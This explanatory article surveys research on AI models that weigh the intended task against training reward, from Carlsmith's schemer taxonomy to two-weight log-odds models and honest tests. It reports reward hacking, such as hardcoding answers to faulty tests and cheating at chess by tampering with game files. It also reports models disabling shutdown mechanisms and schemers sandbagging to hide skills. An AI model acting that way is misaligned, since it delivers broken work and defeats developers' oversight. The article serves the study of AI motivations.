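# AI models motivated partly by the intended task and partly by reward

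## What it means for a model to care about both the task and the reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Companies use this method extensively to train their large language models, especially on programming and other tasks that a computer can score. A model that does good work after this training may be aiming at the intended task (what the developer or user wants done), at the reward, or at both. A model that aims at both is a blend, or mixed model, and its choices depend partly on each.

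### What reward does to a model

The grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output), a human rater, or a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human ratings. Developers also combine graders. For example, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. The simplest training algorithms strengthen each action in proportion to the reward on that attempt, which also strengthens whatever computations in the network favoured the action.

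An episode is all the behaviour that shares one reward. It is usually one attempt at one task, but it need not be, as the AI safety group Redwood Research points out in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). For example, if developers train a model to review its finished work for mistakes and reward the review separately, the work and the review are two episodes, even within a single conversation. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines an episode more exactly as the period of time such that training does not penalise a model for ignoring anything its actions cause after the period ends. To identify episodes in this sense, developers have to look at how training actually updates the model, because a stretch of behaviour they call an episode may not be one.

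None of this implies that a model comes to want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that led to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if the agent already had them and they helped produce the action. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue it, because this selects equally for everything that reliably goes along with high reward. If an agent scores only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting the goal or wanting red things as much as wanting the score. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but most people don't spend their lives pursuing it.

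Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", which amounts to predicting a blend of motives. Turner says little about language models, noting only that pretraining on text changes the starting point. That is now a large omission, because pretraining exposes a language model to text about reinforcement learning before its first episode. Training can then strengthen thoughts about graders that are already there.

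Scoring well by the wrong means does not show that a model wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, mentions an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The study does not count it as a reward seeker, because the agent was not aware of a scoring process that could have guided its behavior.

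### Carlsmith's classes of model

Carlsmith classifies the models that training could produce by what they aim at. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A "training saint" aims at the coins, which Carlsmith calls the specified goal. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" aims at something that merely coincided with coins during training, such as getting anything gold. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" collects coins because they raise its score, and it aims at some part of the scoring process, perhaps the sensor readings, the rater's verdict or the update to its own weights. A "schemer" also pursues the score, but as a way of gaining power later for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith compares the model to an engineer at a widget company, who may care about making good widgets or about getting a good performance review.

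Carlsmith's training saint cares about the specified goal, which is whatever the grader rewards across a wide range of circumstances. This can differ from the intended task, so a training saint can be badly misaligned if its developers reward the wrong thing. For example, when a test suite contains an error, the specified goal is arguably code that passes the suite, while the intended task is still code that works. A model that cares about the intended task therefore matches the training saint only where the grader rewards that task correctly.

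Most of Carlsmith's report treats these classes as pure types, but a few paragraphs discuss "mixed models", which have several of these aims at once. Carlsmith considers them a fairly plausible outcome, although strong training pressure would tend to weaken any component that reduced the model's reward. Carlsmith thinks mixtures are more likely if goal-directedness in neural networks is "messy", meaning that a model's goals are not cleanly separate from its skills and consist of a tangle of local heuristics, patterns of attention and impulses. Mixtures are also harder to analyze, since the aims can combine in many ways. The taxonomy includes models that mix scheming with other motives, and Carlsmith asks whether such a model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous in the way that schemers are.

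### What a motive is

Talk of a network "caring" about something needs a definition, and Mallen and Shlegeris supply one that works without any theory of machine minds. They start from cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the model that influences its actions, possibly only in certain contexts, and its influence is the degree to which it is responsible for what the model does. One way to make this precise is to remove the pattern, for instance by setting some of the network's weights to zero, and to measure how far the model's behaviour moves:

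influence in a context = KL( model without the pattern ‖ model as it is )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the model's probabilities for its possible actions before and after the removal. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the formula only as an illustration, since there is no agreed method for cleanly removing a pattern from a network.

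Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a cognitive pattern that favours actions it believes will lead to some outcome X. For a reward-seeking motivation, X is high reward. X can also be something very modest, such as a closing bracket after every opening bracket, and a motivation may push for as much X as possible or only tilt choices towards more of it. They describe models this way to predict outputs from inputs, and do not claim that the network contains a part structured like a motive or a belief. Similarly, the weight of a motive in a blend summarises how strongly reward or the task influences the model's choices, and need not correspond to any quantity stored in the network.

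This definition fits any behaviour, because one can always redescribe what a model did as a set of motivations, each aimed at exactly the action it took in that context. Mallen and Shlegeris see this as an advantage, because it lets them handle rote rules and far-sighted goals in one framework. But it also means that calling a model a blend of two motives is informative only if those motives predict what the model will do in situations other than the ones that prompted the description.

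### Three forms of blend

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that counts the days between two dates, and scores the result with twenty tests. One test doesn't account for leap years, so it expects 365 days between 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2025 instead of 366. A correct function passes only the other nineteen, but the agent can pass all twenty by adding a line that returns 365 for those two dates.

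In a *weighed* blend, both motives bear on this single decision. The extra line gains a twentieth of the test score and causes a wrong answer in one rare case. A model with a moderate interest in reward might leave the line out, but put it in if the developer gave reward only for a perfect score. Even then, it might refuse if the only way to satisfy the faulty test were to ignore leap years altogether and break the function for every user. This form is distinguished by how the choice changes with the size of the stakes on either side. The model also weighs the two motives when every test is correct. If a reward model in the same setup gives higher scores to long comments, the agent will write comments somewhat longer than the user needs. The *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses the term "weighted compromise" for goals that trade off against each other in all circumstances.

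Another agent may have a *context-dependent* interest in reward. In an automated coding environment with a test runner, it adds the line. When a user in an ordinary chat asks for the same function and pastes in the same twenty tests, it writes correct code and mentions that one of the tests is wrong. AI 2027 describes this pattern as an "if-else" compromise. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a similar real case, a model studied by Anthropic researchers that cared about reward hacking in coding contexts and behaved well in chat. Højmark and colleagues think a model could rely on a sense of what satisfies users in conversation, yet reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments. They therefore treat reward seeking as a property of a model on a stated range of inputs. This means a single figure for "how much this model cares about reward" can mislead, because an agent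 that adds the line half the time may care equally about the task and the reward in every context, or may care about nothing but reward in half of its contexts.

A model can also care about reward in every context even though this rarely affects what it does. Mallen and Shlegeris call this kind of motivation *sparse*. Suppose an agent always wants every test to pass, including the wrong ones. Given nineteen sound tests, it writes the same code as an agent that wants only a correct function, because there is no other way to pass them. Its interest in reward changes its behavior only when the faulty test appears, but then it does so in the chat as well, where the agent with the context-dependent motive behaved honestly.

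Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that a less influential kludge could supplement a model's intended motives. This kludge would be a collection of sparse, narrow unintended motives that apply where the intended ones would lose reward. Such a model would be motivated mostly by the task, and it would care about reward only in scattered special cases, without a general wish to score well.

The three forms can occur together. Once the faulty test appears, an agent that wants all tests to pass must still weigh that goal against any concern it has for correct code, and it may do this in the test runner but never in the chat.

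### What can pass for a blend

An agent that adds the line for 1 January 2024 is reward hacking, because its behaviour scores well without doing the intended task. This does not establish that the agent is a blend, since it could be acting from habit. The post accompanying *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to put a "skip" marker on difficult tests so that the test runner passes over them. The model can do this every time without reasoning about what the grader rewards. Redwood Research likewise classes the rote habit of hardcoding answers to faulty tests as reward hacking and distinguishes it from reward seeking. In principle, changing the agent's beliefs can show whether it has a habit or wants reward. If it comes to believe that the grader deducts points for special-case lines,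 it will stop writing them only if it wants reward. Højmark and colleagues use this idea to measure reward seeking, which they define by how far behaviour responds to beliefs about the grader.

The line between a habit and a wish for reward is blurry. A standing wish to make every test pass falls somewhere in between, and Redwood Research extends its analysis of reward seekers to models that pursue only a rough sense of scoring well. The difference still affects behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, argues that a more capable, coherent reward seeker would have reason to find creative ways to get reward, including ways nobody saw in training. Habits tuned to the training tasks are unlikely to produce such strategies. On the other hand, a reward seeker may never hack at all if it expects honest work to score best.

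Awareness of the grader is also distinct from reward seeking. A model may infer that a hidden test expects 365, reason at length about how its developers will evaluate the answer, and then write the correct function anyway. Researchers call such reasoning metagaming when it concerns oversight outside the task's scenario. Reward seeking does not require metagaming, because the task itself may describe the grader, and a model can then pursue the score without considering anything outside the scenario. Anthropic has published measurements of how often its models internally represent a grader, but Højmark and colleagues say that these do not directly measure reward seeking.

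A model can hardcode the answer to a test because it is mistaken about what the developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an aligned model that loses reward because it refuses to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might teach it to want the test to pass, or it might leave the model's motives unchanged and teach it that the developers prefer hardcoding. In the second case, the model is still trying to do the intended task but misunderstands what the task is. The two models behave differently once the developers convince them that hardcoded answers are unwanted.

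Finally, a model may want reward only as a means. Carlsmith calls reward seeking terminal when the model values scoring well for its own sake, and instrumental when the score serves some other end, as when an employee wants good reviews in order to get a raise. That end can be harmless; Carlsmith's example is an AI that wants its designers to get raises. A model that cares only about writing good code could add the line for 1 January 2024 because it expects training to alter models that score badly, and it wants to go on writing good code. From the outside, this model seems to care about both the task and the reward, but it seeks reward only as long as graders can affect whether it goes on writing good code. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward seeking covers both kinds, because under oversight both appear as behaviour that follows the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

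Telling the two apart in a real model is hard. When researchers examined o3's reasoning at the end of OpenAI's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, a common reaction was that the model simply wanted reward on the episode. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of those researchers replied that the correct reading was "we can't tell what it is". The usual proposal is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for behaviour they would not want. A model that values reward on the episode for its own sake should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove the tendency, while a model that needs their trust for some later purpose has a reason to decline. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and it may well not, because developers could interrupt the episode as soon as the model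 misbehaves and train against what they saw.

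## Why the two weights show only when task success and reward come apart

In an agreement episode, the best action for the task also earns the most reward. This happens when a correct grader gives its highest score to the best work. A model trying to do the task well and a model trying to get a high score will then choose the same action, so agreement episodes cannot show how much each motive counts. In a conflict episode, the task and the reward favour different actions, for example when a faulty test expects the wrong number of days in a leap year.

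### A two-weight model of choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B. Let t be +1 if A is better for the task and −1 if B is, and let r be +1 if A earns more reward and −1 if B does. Two weights, w_T for the task and w_R for reward, set how strongly each motive moves the choice:

log-odds of choosing A over B = w_T·t + w_R·r

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of A, 2 to 88%, and 4 to 98%. The formula is an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

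Suppose three agents have weights (w_T, w_R) of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). In an agreement episode, the log-odds of the shared best action are w_T + w_R, which is 4 for all three. Each agent takes that action 98% of the time, so no number of agreement episodes would tell them apart. In a conflict episode, the log-odds of the best action for the task are w_T − w_R, so the (3, 1) agent takes it 88% of the time, the (2, 2) agent 50% and the (1, 3) agent 12%.

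Conflict episodes alone cannot determine both weights either. In these episodes, an agent with weights (0, 0) picks at random and so takes the task's action half of the time, as the (2, 2) agent does. Agreement episodes distinguish the two because the random agent gets only half of them right. An evaluator therefore needs agreement episodes to estimate the sum of the weights and conflict episodes to estimate the difference. The sum is harder to measure because capable agents rarely err when the task and the reward favor the same action. An agent whose weights add up to 4 errs about 18 times in a thousand, compared with about 7 times if they add up to 5.

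If both actions earn the same reward, r is 0 and only the task weight matters. Likewise, only the reward weight matters if the user doesn't care which action the agent takes, because t is then 0.

| Episode | Action counted | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | best for both | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Conflict | better for the task | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Equal reward | better for the task | 95% | 88% | 73% |
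| Task indifferent | better rewarded | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The table has four rates but the formula has only two unknown weights, so the formula can fail to fit them. If an agent's agreement and conflict rates fit weights of (2, 2), but it does the better work only 74% of the time when the reward is equal, no single pair of weights describes the agent.

An agent's *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which its behaviour in training was the best available. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level, so the set included both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Carlsmith uses gold coins to illustrate a blend of motives. If a model wants both reward and anything gold, its interest in gold doesn't reduce its reward until an episode contains gold cupcakes as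 well as gold coins. Similarly, if a model trains only on episodes where task success and reward agree, its training-compatible goal set contains the pure task motive, the pure reward motive and every mixture of the two.

Formulas of this kind are also useful for real models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) fitted one to over 600,000 samples from 23 language models. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They independently varied 12 features of each environment, including whether humans would review the model's actions and whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the humans. Their formula adds an effect for each feature to a constant for each pairing of model and environment.

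The constant also matters for blends, because an agent may lean towards an action out of habit or because it takes less typing, and a single conflict rate mixes this lean with the two weights. If an evaluator reverses which action the grader favours and changes nothing else, the log-odds move by exactly 2·w_R, whatever the lean and the task weight are. For instance, the (3, 1) agent writes the wrong code 12% of the time when a faulty test rewards it and 2% when a correct test penalises it. This is a shift of 2 in log-odds, so the reward weight is 1. Højmark and colleagues base their measurement on such a reversal, by instilling opposite beliefs about the grader. Järviniemi and colleagues argue more generally that changes in a rate separate explanations better than the rate itself. For example, a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may just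 dislike interfering with any procedure humans have set up.

In early versions of the environments, the models typically never misbehaved, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify the environments until some did. This kind of adjustment can mislead researchers about the effect of reward. If they adjust a scenario until a model hacks and then remove the reward for hacking, the hacking rate will probably fall even if reward had nothing to do with it, because they selected the scenario for an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

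Features that bear on a strategic agent's interests explained the models' behaviour about as well as features such as the wording of instructions, irrelevant filler text and the date. This suggests that a formula with two motives leaves out much of what influences a real model's behaviour.

### What the size of the stakes adds

So far every conflict has been equally sharp. Now let the task value and the reward vary in size, and consider an agent that always picks its best option. It takes a hack if the reward it gains, multiplied by w_R, exceeds the task value it loses, multiplied by w_T. In other words, it hacks if

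w_R / w_T > task value lost / reward gained

An agent will take a hack that lowers task value by 0.6 and raises reward by 0.3 only if its ratio w_R/w_T exceeds 2. It will take one that lowers task value by 0.2 and raises reward by 0.4 if its ratio exceeds 0.5. An agent that declines the first hack and takes the second therefore has a ratio between 0.5 and 2. The evaluator can then offer a hack that lowers task value by 0.3 and raises reward by the same amount. If the agent takes it, the ratio is above 1, and a hack that lowers task value by 0.45 and raises reward by 0.3 will show whether it is also above 1.5. The evaluator can estimate the ratio fairly closely from a few such choices.

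These choices do not reveal the size of either weight, because an agent with weights (1, 1) makes the same choices as one with (10, 10). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about comparisons between two courses of behaviour. Noiseless comparisons reveal only which one the chooser values more. If the chooser makes mistakes, and makes them less often as the gap in value grows, their frequency also reveals the size of the gap. This inference relies heavily on the mistakes following a precise statistical form. The weights in the log-odds formula depend on the same assumption.

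A more practical problem is that the evaluator has to put a number on task value, and the agent may value the task differently. If the evaluator decides that a broken edge case reduces task value by 0.2, but the agent puts the loss at 0.02, the agent will hack readily and seem to have a large reward weight, even though it only differs from the evaluator on how much the edge case matters. A ratio of the two weights is therefore most useful for comparing models, or checkpoints of one model, on the same set of choices.

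In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (2026), Gerson and Aditya varied a price in this way for real models. They had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play chess and a large version of tic-tac-toe against strong computer opponents. The models earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss or draw. They could cheat by tampering with the game's files, or they could buy legitimate hints at a stated price. Before the official game, each model read the game's code and played a practice game, so that differences in hacking would not arise merely because some models missed the exploit or underestimated the opponent.

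With 20 runs at each price, all three models cheated more and bought fewer hints as the price of a hint rose. They almost never bought one at 11 points, where a win with one hint scores no better than a loss. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most and GPT-5 least in both games. Less capable models, such as o3-mini, often bought the hint even when winning with it scored no better than losing, so the method would be a poor measure of their priorities.

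This is good evidence that capable models weigh the downsides of hacking, but it does not measure how much weight they give to reward. The prompt told the models that their task was to get the highest score they could, so even a model that wanted only to follow its instructions had a reason to want points. The experiment measured how many points a model would give up to avoid cheating. Gerson and Aditya list a desire for reward and a desire to complete the user's task as separate possible motives, and they do not claim to have shown which one drove the models' behavior.

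### How task and reward come apart

Grader errors are the most familiar reason that task success and reward diverge. A test may expect a wrong answer, or the agent may be able to interfere with the scoring. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from metadata or tampering with functions relevant to the evaluation. An answer inferred from metadata may still be correct and do the user very little harm, while a model that tampers with the evaluation may deliver work that doesn't function. Each shortcut therefore has its own threshold ratio, and a record of which shortcuts a model accepts is better evidence of its weights than a total count of exploits.

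An error in a test has another drawback, because the agent also learns from tests what the developers want. *Steering RL training* (2025), a study of ways to prevent reward hacking, warns that wrong hints and incorrect unit tests can cause instruction confusion. Its design always keeps the correct answer worthwhile, so a model has to choose explicitly to hack. For the date-counting function, an evaluator could make all twenty tests correct but let the agent edit the file that reports their results.

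Grading also omits things that users care about. The twenty tests might never check what the function does if someone enters the dates in the wrong order. A model that handles this case anyway gains no reward for it, so its effort reflects the task weight alone, as in the equal-reward row of the table. This inference holds only if the extra effort doesn't lower the reward. If training penalises long answers, the episode becomes a mild conflict, and a model that skips the unscored work may be responding to the penalty.

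Evaluators can also remove the grader. If the agent knows that nothing it does will affect any score, any care it takes must come from something other than reward. But a reward seeker may well be unsure that there is no grader. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that a reward seeker in ordinary use will probably act on the possibility that it is still in training. Its choice makes no difference to its reward if nobody is scoring it, so even a small chance of a hidden grader is enough to make it work carefully.

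Finally, developers can openly offer reward for bad work, which removes doubt about what the grader will reward. If they also say plainly that the work is bad, the intended task is clear too.

### Honest tests

An open offer of reward for bad work is one kind of "honest test", Carlsmith's term for any situation in which a model's best strategy really is to reveal its true goals. For example, developers could let a model manipulate every part of the process that assigns its reward, and watch whether it sets its own score to the maximum. In a trap, developers instead deceive the model about its situation, perhaps by making it think it has a chance to escape. Carlsmith worries that sufficiently advanced models may detect traps. Honest tests don't require deception, but developers who often set traps elsewhere will find it harder to make a model believe an honest offer.

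A pure reward seeker will accept any offer of extra reward for doing a task worse, as long as it believes the offer, no matter how small the reward or how bad the work. An agent with both motives may accept some offers and decline others. Suppose an agent gives the two motives equal weight, and developers offer it 0.4 of extra reward. It will leave a minor result out of a summary, which loses 0.1 of task value, but it won't invent data, which loses 0.8. If an agent believes the offers and always chooses the option it values most, declining even one shows that it isn't a pure reward seeker, and accepting even one shows that it isn't motivated only by the task.

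It is much harder to show that the reward weight is zero. An agent whose ratio is 0.1 declines both of these offers, just as an agent that cares only about the task would. To distinguish the two, the developers would have to offer the same 0.4 reward for something that reduces task success by less than 0.04, such as a slightly misleading heading. Each refusal lowers the highest ratio the agent could have, but no finite number of refusals lowers it to zero.

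Refusals become ambiguous again if the model might be partly a schemer that wants to keep the developers' trust. The developers could separately vary the damage and whether they would find out. A model that declines because it cares about the work should become more willing as the damage shrinks, while the answer of one protecting its reputation should depend more on whether they would find out. The developers can also look for deliberate underperformance on work they can check. Carlsmith's example is a task to hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. A model that wants reward on the episode has no reason to hold back, because success is easy to verify and earns full reward, whereas a schemer might want to hide the skill.

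Carlsmith warns that if developers respond to the results by simply training a model to stop accepting bad offers, it may learn to go after reward only when it thinks humans won't notice. The next honest test would then be less informative.

### Three models that imitate a blend

A model can also seem to have two motives when it has only one, and the imitation can be exact.

An agent with weights (4, 0) cares only about the task, but it can behave like a blend if it is unsure what the task is. Suppose it sees the test that expects 365 days and thinks there is a 25% chance that the developers want 365, perhaps because they use a simplified calendar. The expected value of t for correct code is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the log-odds are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the agent writes correct code 88% of the time. It also takes the shared best action in 98% of agreement episodes, so both rates match those of the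 (3, 1) blend. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it matches the (2, 2) blend instead.

Once the developers explain that the function must follow the real calendar, the task-only agent writes correct code 98% of the time, while the (3, 1) blend stays at 88%. They must also make clear that the faulty test still counts towards the score. Otherwise a model motivated by reward might take the explanation as a hint that the grader has changed, and improve too.

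*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar case of apparent resistance to shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and they stopped disabling the mechanism when the researchers specified that the shutdown instruction had priority. The same article mentions that Gemini models often treat test environments as puzzles that call for unconventional solutions, or as simulations in which nothing has consequences. Such a model may hack often because it is sincerely trying to do what it thinks the test is for.

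An agent that cares only about reward, with weights (0, 4), can behave correctly at the same rates as the (2, 2) blend. If it sees the faulty test but thinks there is a 50% chance that a careful reviewer will set the score instead and penalise the special-case line, the two possibilities cancel out and it writes correct code half of the time. If no grader is present but it thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden one is rewarding good work, the log-odds of good work are 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it does good work 88% of the time. The two agents also match in agreement episodes.

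These models behave differently when the agent has convincing evidence about the score. If the agent becomes sure that only the visible tests count, a pure reward seeker adds the line 98% of the time, while the (2, 2) blend still adds it only half of the time. If the agent becomes sure that nobody is scoring it, the reward seeker's rate of good work falls from 88% to 50%, while the blend's stays the same.

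The last imitation is a model that switches between pure motives, with weights (4, 0) in half of its contexts and (0, 4) in the other half. Averaged over all contexts, it takes the shared best action 98% of the time in agreement episodes and the task's action 50% of the time in conflict episodes, just as the (2, 2) blend does. Sorting the conflict episodes by context distinguishes it from the blend, because it takes the task's action 98% of the time in one kind of context and 2% in the other.

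Evaluators may not know which feature of the context makes the model switch between motivations, but equal-reward episodes still help them tell the switching model from the (2, 2) blend. The switching model does the better work in 98% of those episodes when it is motivated by the task and in 50% when it is motivated by reward, for an average of 74%. The blend would do the better work in 88%.

The switch can also happen in the middle of an episode. Gerson and Aditya reran parts of o3's games from different points and found that its early actions changed what it did later. After its first few actions in one game, o3 was about equally likely to cheat or buy a hint. Once it had gone straight to the practice game instead of trying to inspect the opponent's code, it bought a hint in about 80% of reruns. In other games, trying to inspect that code made o3 more likely to cheat, even though the attempt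 failed and gave it no useful information. An evaluator who saw only the final choices might describe o3 as evenly divided, when much of the decision depended on its actions a few steps earlier. Gerson and Aditya reran only four games this way, so the evidence is moderate.

### What behaviour cannot settle

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour by finding a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Here a "reward function" is the goal that an observer attributes to the agent, which need not match any score in its training. The central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the observed behaviour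 beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but for a model seen only in agreement episodes, the choice between the task and reward would have nothing to do with the model.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching an agent pursue the same goal in sufficiently different environments, provided the agent's choices have a certain kind of randomness. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments. For blends, this favours using many kinds of episode in which task success and reward conflict over repeating one kind.

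Skalse and colleagues also proved that an inferred goal can fail badly in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and the agent's behaviour shows only that the action is worth 1 to it on average. X and Y might each be worth 1, or X might be worth 5 and Y −3. Both possibilities fit the behaviour perfectly, even with unlimited data. If the action always leads to Y in deployment, the agent will find it attractive if Y is worth 1 but avoid it if Y is worth −3. The result depends on the agent valuing what its actions lead to, which seems right for a model that cares whether its code works or its tests pass.

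Even an observer who sees how an agent behaves in every possible environment can't determine its goal from that behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate an agent's goal from its planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. They prove that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. An agent that adds the special-case line might want reward and plan well, or it might want correct code but have a mistaken belief about leap years. It might even want to fail every test but systematically choose the actions that least serve that goal.

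Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last possibility can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated, because reversing both the goal and the planner produces exactly the same behaviour and makes the explanation hardly any longer. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about how the agent plans, which observation alone cannot supply. The two-weight formula assumes that the agent tends to choose what it values and errs in a regular way. For language models, we don't need to take the perverse agent very seriously, but a model that wants correct code and misunderstands the situation is an ordinary possibility.

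Other kinds of evidence could supply some of the missing information. *From personas to intentions* (2026), a proposal for a science of AI motivations, recommends looking inside the network and changing the model's situation so that rival explanations predict different behaviour. One of its aims is to predict the boundary at which one drive gives way to another, which the series of hacks with different trade-offs also tries to locate. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* (2026), written by a member of the UK AI Security Institute team behind *Propensity Inference*, recommends that researchers state their model of an AI's decision-making explicitly and judge it by how well it predicts behaviour in held-out environments. For example, an evaluator who fitted weights of (2, 2) to a model's coding choices would have to predict how often the same model pads a research summary to please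 a grader that rewards length, before seeing the results.

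## Arguments over whether training purifies a blend or leaves it in place

Suppose evaluators find that a model gives the intended task three times as much weight as reward in its choices, and its developers then train it for another month. Some arguments imply that it will end up close to a pure reward seeker, and others that it will still be a blend. Both kinds of argument are based on how training algorithms work and on analogies with people and evolution, with very little measurement of real models.

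### How a motive loses weight

The basic argument that blends are unstable comes from Carlsmith's *Why focus on schemers in particular*, part of the *Scheming AIs* report. He considers the model that wants both reward and anything gold, while its developers reward it only for gold coins. When some episodes also contain gold cupcakes, the model sometimes goes for a cupcake because it wants gold, so it collects fewer coins and earns less reward. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, changes the network in small steps that tend to raise reward, so in episodes with cupcakes it weakens the desire for gold.

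Whenever the grader makes a mistake, a concern for the intended task is in the same position as the wish for gold. Suppose one of the date-counting function's twenty tests is faulty and the agent always passes the other nineteen. With a weight of 3 on the task and 1 on reward, it adds the special-case line 12% of the time and passes 19.12 tests on average. The average rises to 19.5 with weights of (2, 2) and 19.88 with (1, 3). Each small shift of weight from the task to reward raises the score a little, so SGD can move the weights in that direction. If all twenty tests are correct, only the sum of the two weights matters, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the score.

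Training can also act against the reward motive. An agent that wrongly expects the grader to like long comments will write them to score well, but they will lower its reward. Training would then weaken the agent's interest in reward or correct its belief about the grader.

Carlsmith adds that SGD might favour one motive even when both lead to the same actions, because some goals are simpler than others and some take less reasoning to pursue. A slight preference of this kind could gradually push a blend towards a single motive. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith considers whether training might first produce a schemer, then turn it into a model that simply wants reward, because the schemer spends extra time on strategy. Training might instead turn a reward seeker into a schemer, because schemers can have simpler goals.

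Simplicity and speed can favour different models, and this may be true of blends as well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that one general motive might take up fewer parameters than many narrow ones, but that narrow habits are faster than working out what would score well. Pressure for speed could therefore preserve a kludge of such habits. Vivek Hebbar, whose argument the essay cites, points out that a model with a general motive can use fast habits too, as long as it knows when to override them. This weakens the argument that speed favours kludges, but it also means that a reward seeker could rely mostly on the same habits as a kludge and differ from it only in the rare episodes where those habits fail.

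It's unclear whether speed matters apart from its effect on reward. A reader raised this doubt in the discussion of the essay, and the reply was that some speed pressures, such as a penalty on long answers, work through reward, but others don't. For example, the number of layers in a language model limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence before producing each piece of text.

### Why varied training favours general motives

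Mallen and Shlegeris give a more specific reason to expect purer models. If an agent trains on a hundred kinds of task, each with a grader that makes its own mistakes, a habit of satisfying faulty date tests earns reward in only one of them, whereas a wish to score well can earn it in all hundred. On a new kind of task, the agent has no suitable habit yet, but it may be able to work out what the grader will reward. If it acts on this and scores well, training strengthens the general wish to score well. They compare this to how language models learn grammar and facts that help with many texts, rather than just memorising each text separately.

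The analogy is imperfect. One reader pointed out in the discussion of the essay that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, and larger models seem to memorise a larger share. A network can evidently learn more general patterns and memorise more special cases at the same time.

Turner noticed the same effect of variety in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, while each reinforces its own skills only narrowly. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

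The argument from generality is much stronger against narrow motives than against a broad intended one. "Do what the developers asked" applies to mazes, sonnets and date functions as widely as "get a high score" does, so a blend of the two contains no narrow motive for training to replace. The wish for reward has an advantage only in episodes where the two motives conflict, and the argument therefore depends on how often those episodes occur.

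Training might also erode restraints that go unused. Redwood Research makes this argument about schemers. Part of a schemer's reasoning is that it should stop pursuing reward when a better route to power appears. If no such route appears in training, that part may atrophy. Similarly, an agent that pursues reward in coding but not in chat could lose its restraint if its later training is all coding, because the restraint would go unused and a network without it would be simpler. But reward doesn't push SGD to remove a restraint that never affects an action. Something else would have to remove it, such as a general penalty on large weights or interference from other changes to the network.

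### The causal graph and the fitness of a motive

The behavioural selection model represents these pressures in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the graph for a coding agent, a cognitive pattern influences the agent's actions, which affect how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives. These two results together determine the reward, which affects how much influence the pattern has on the finished model. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it favours increase its own influence through this chain.

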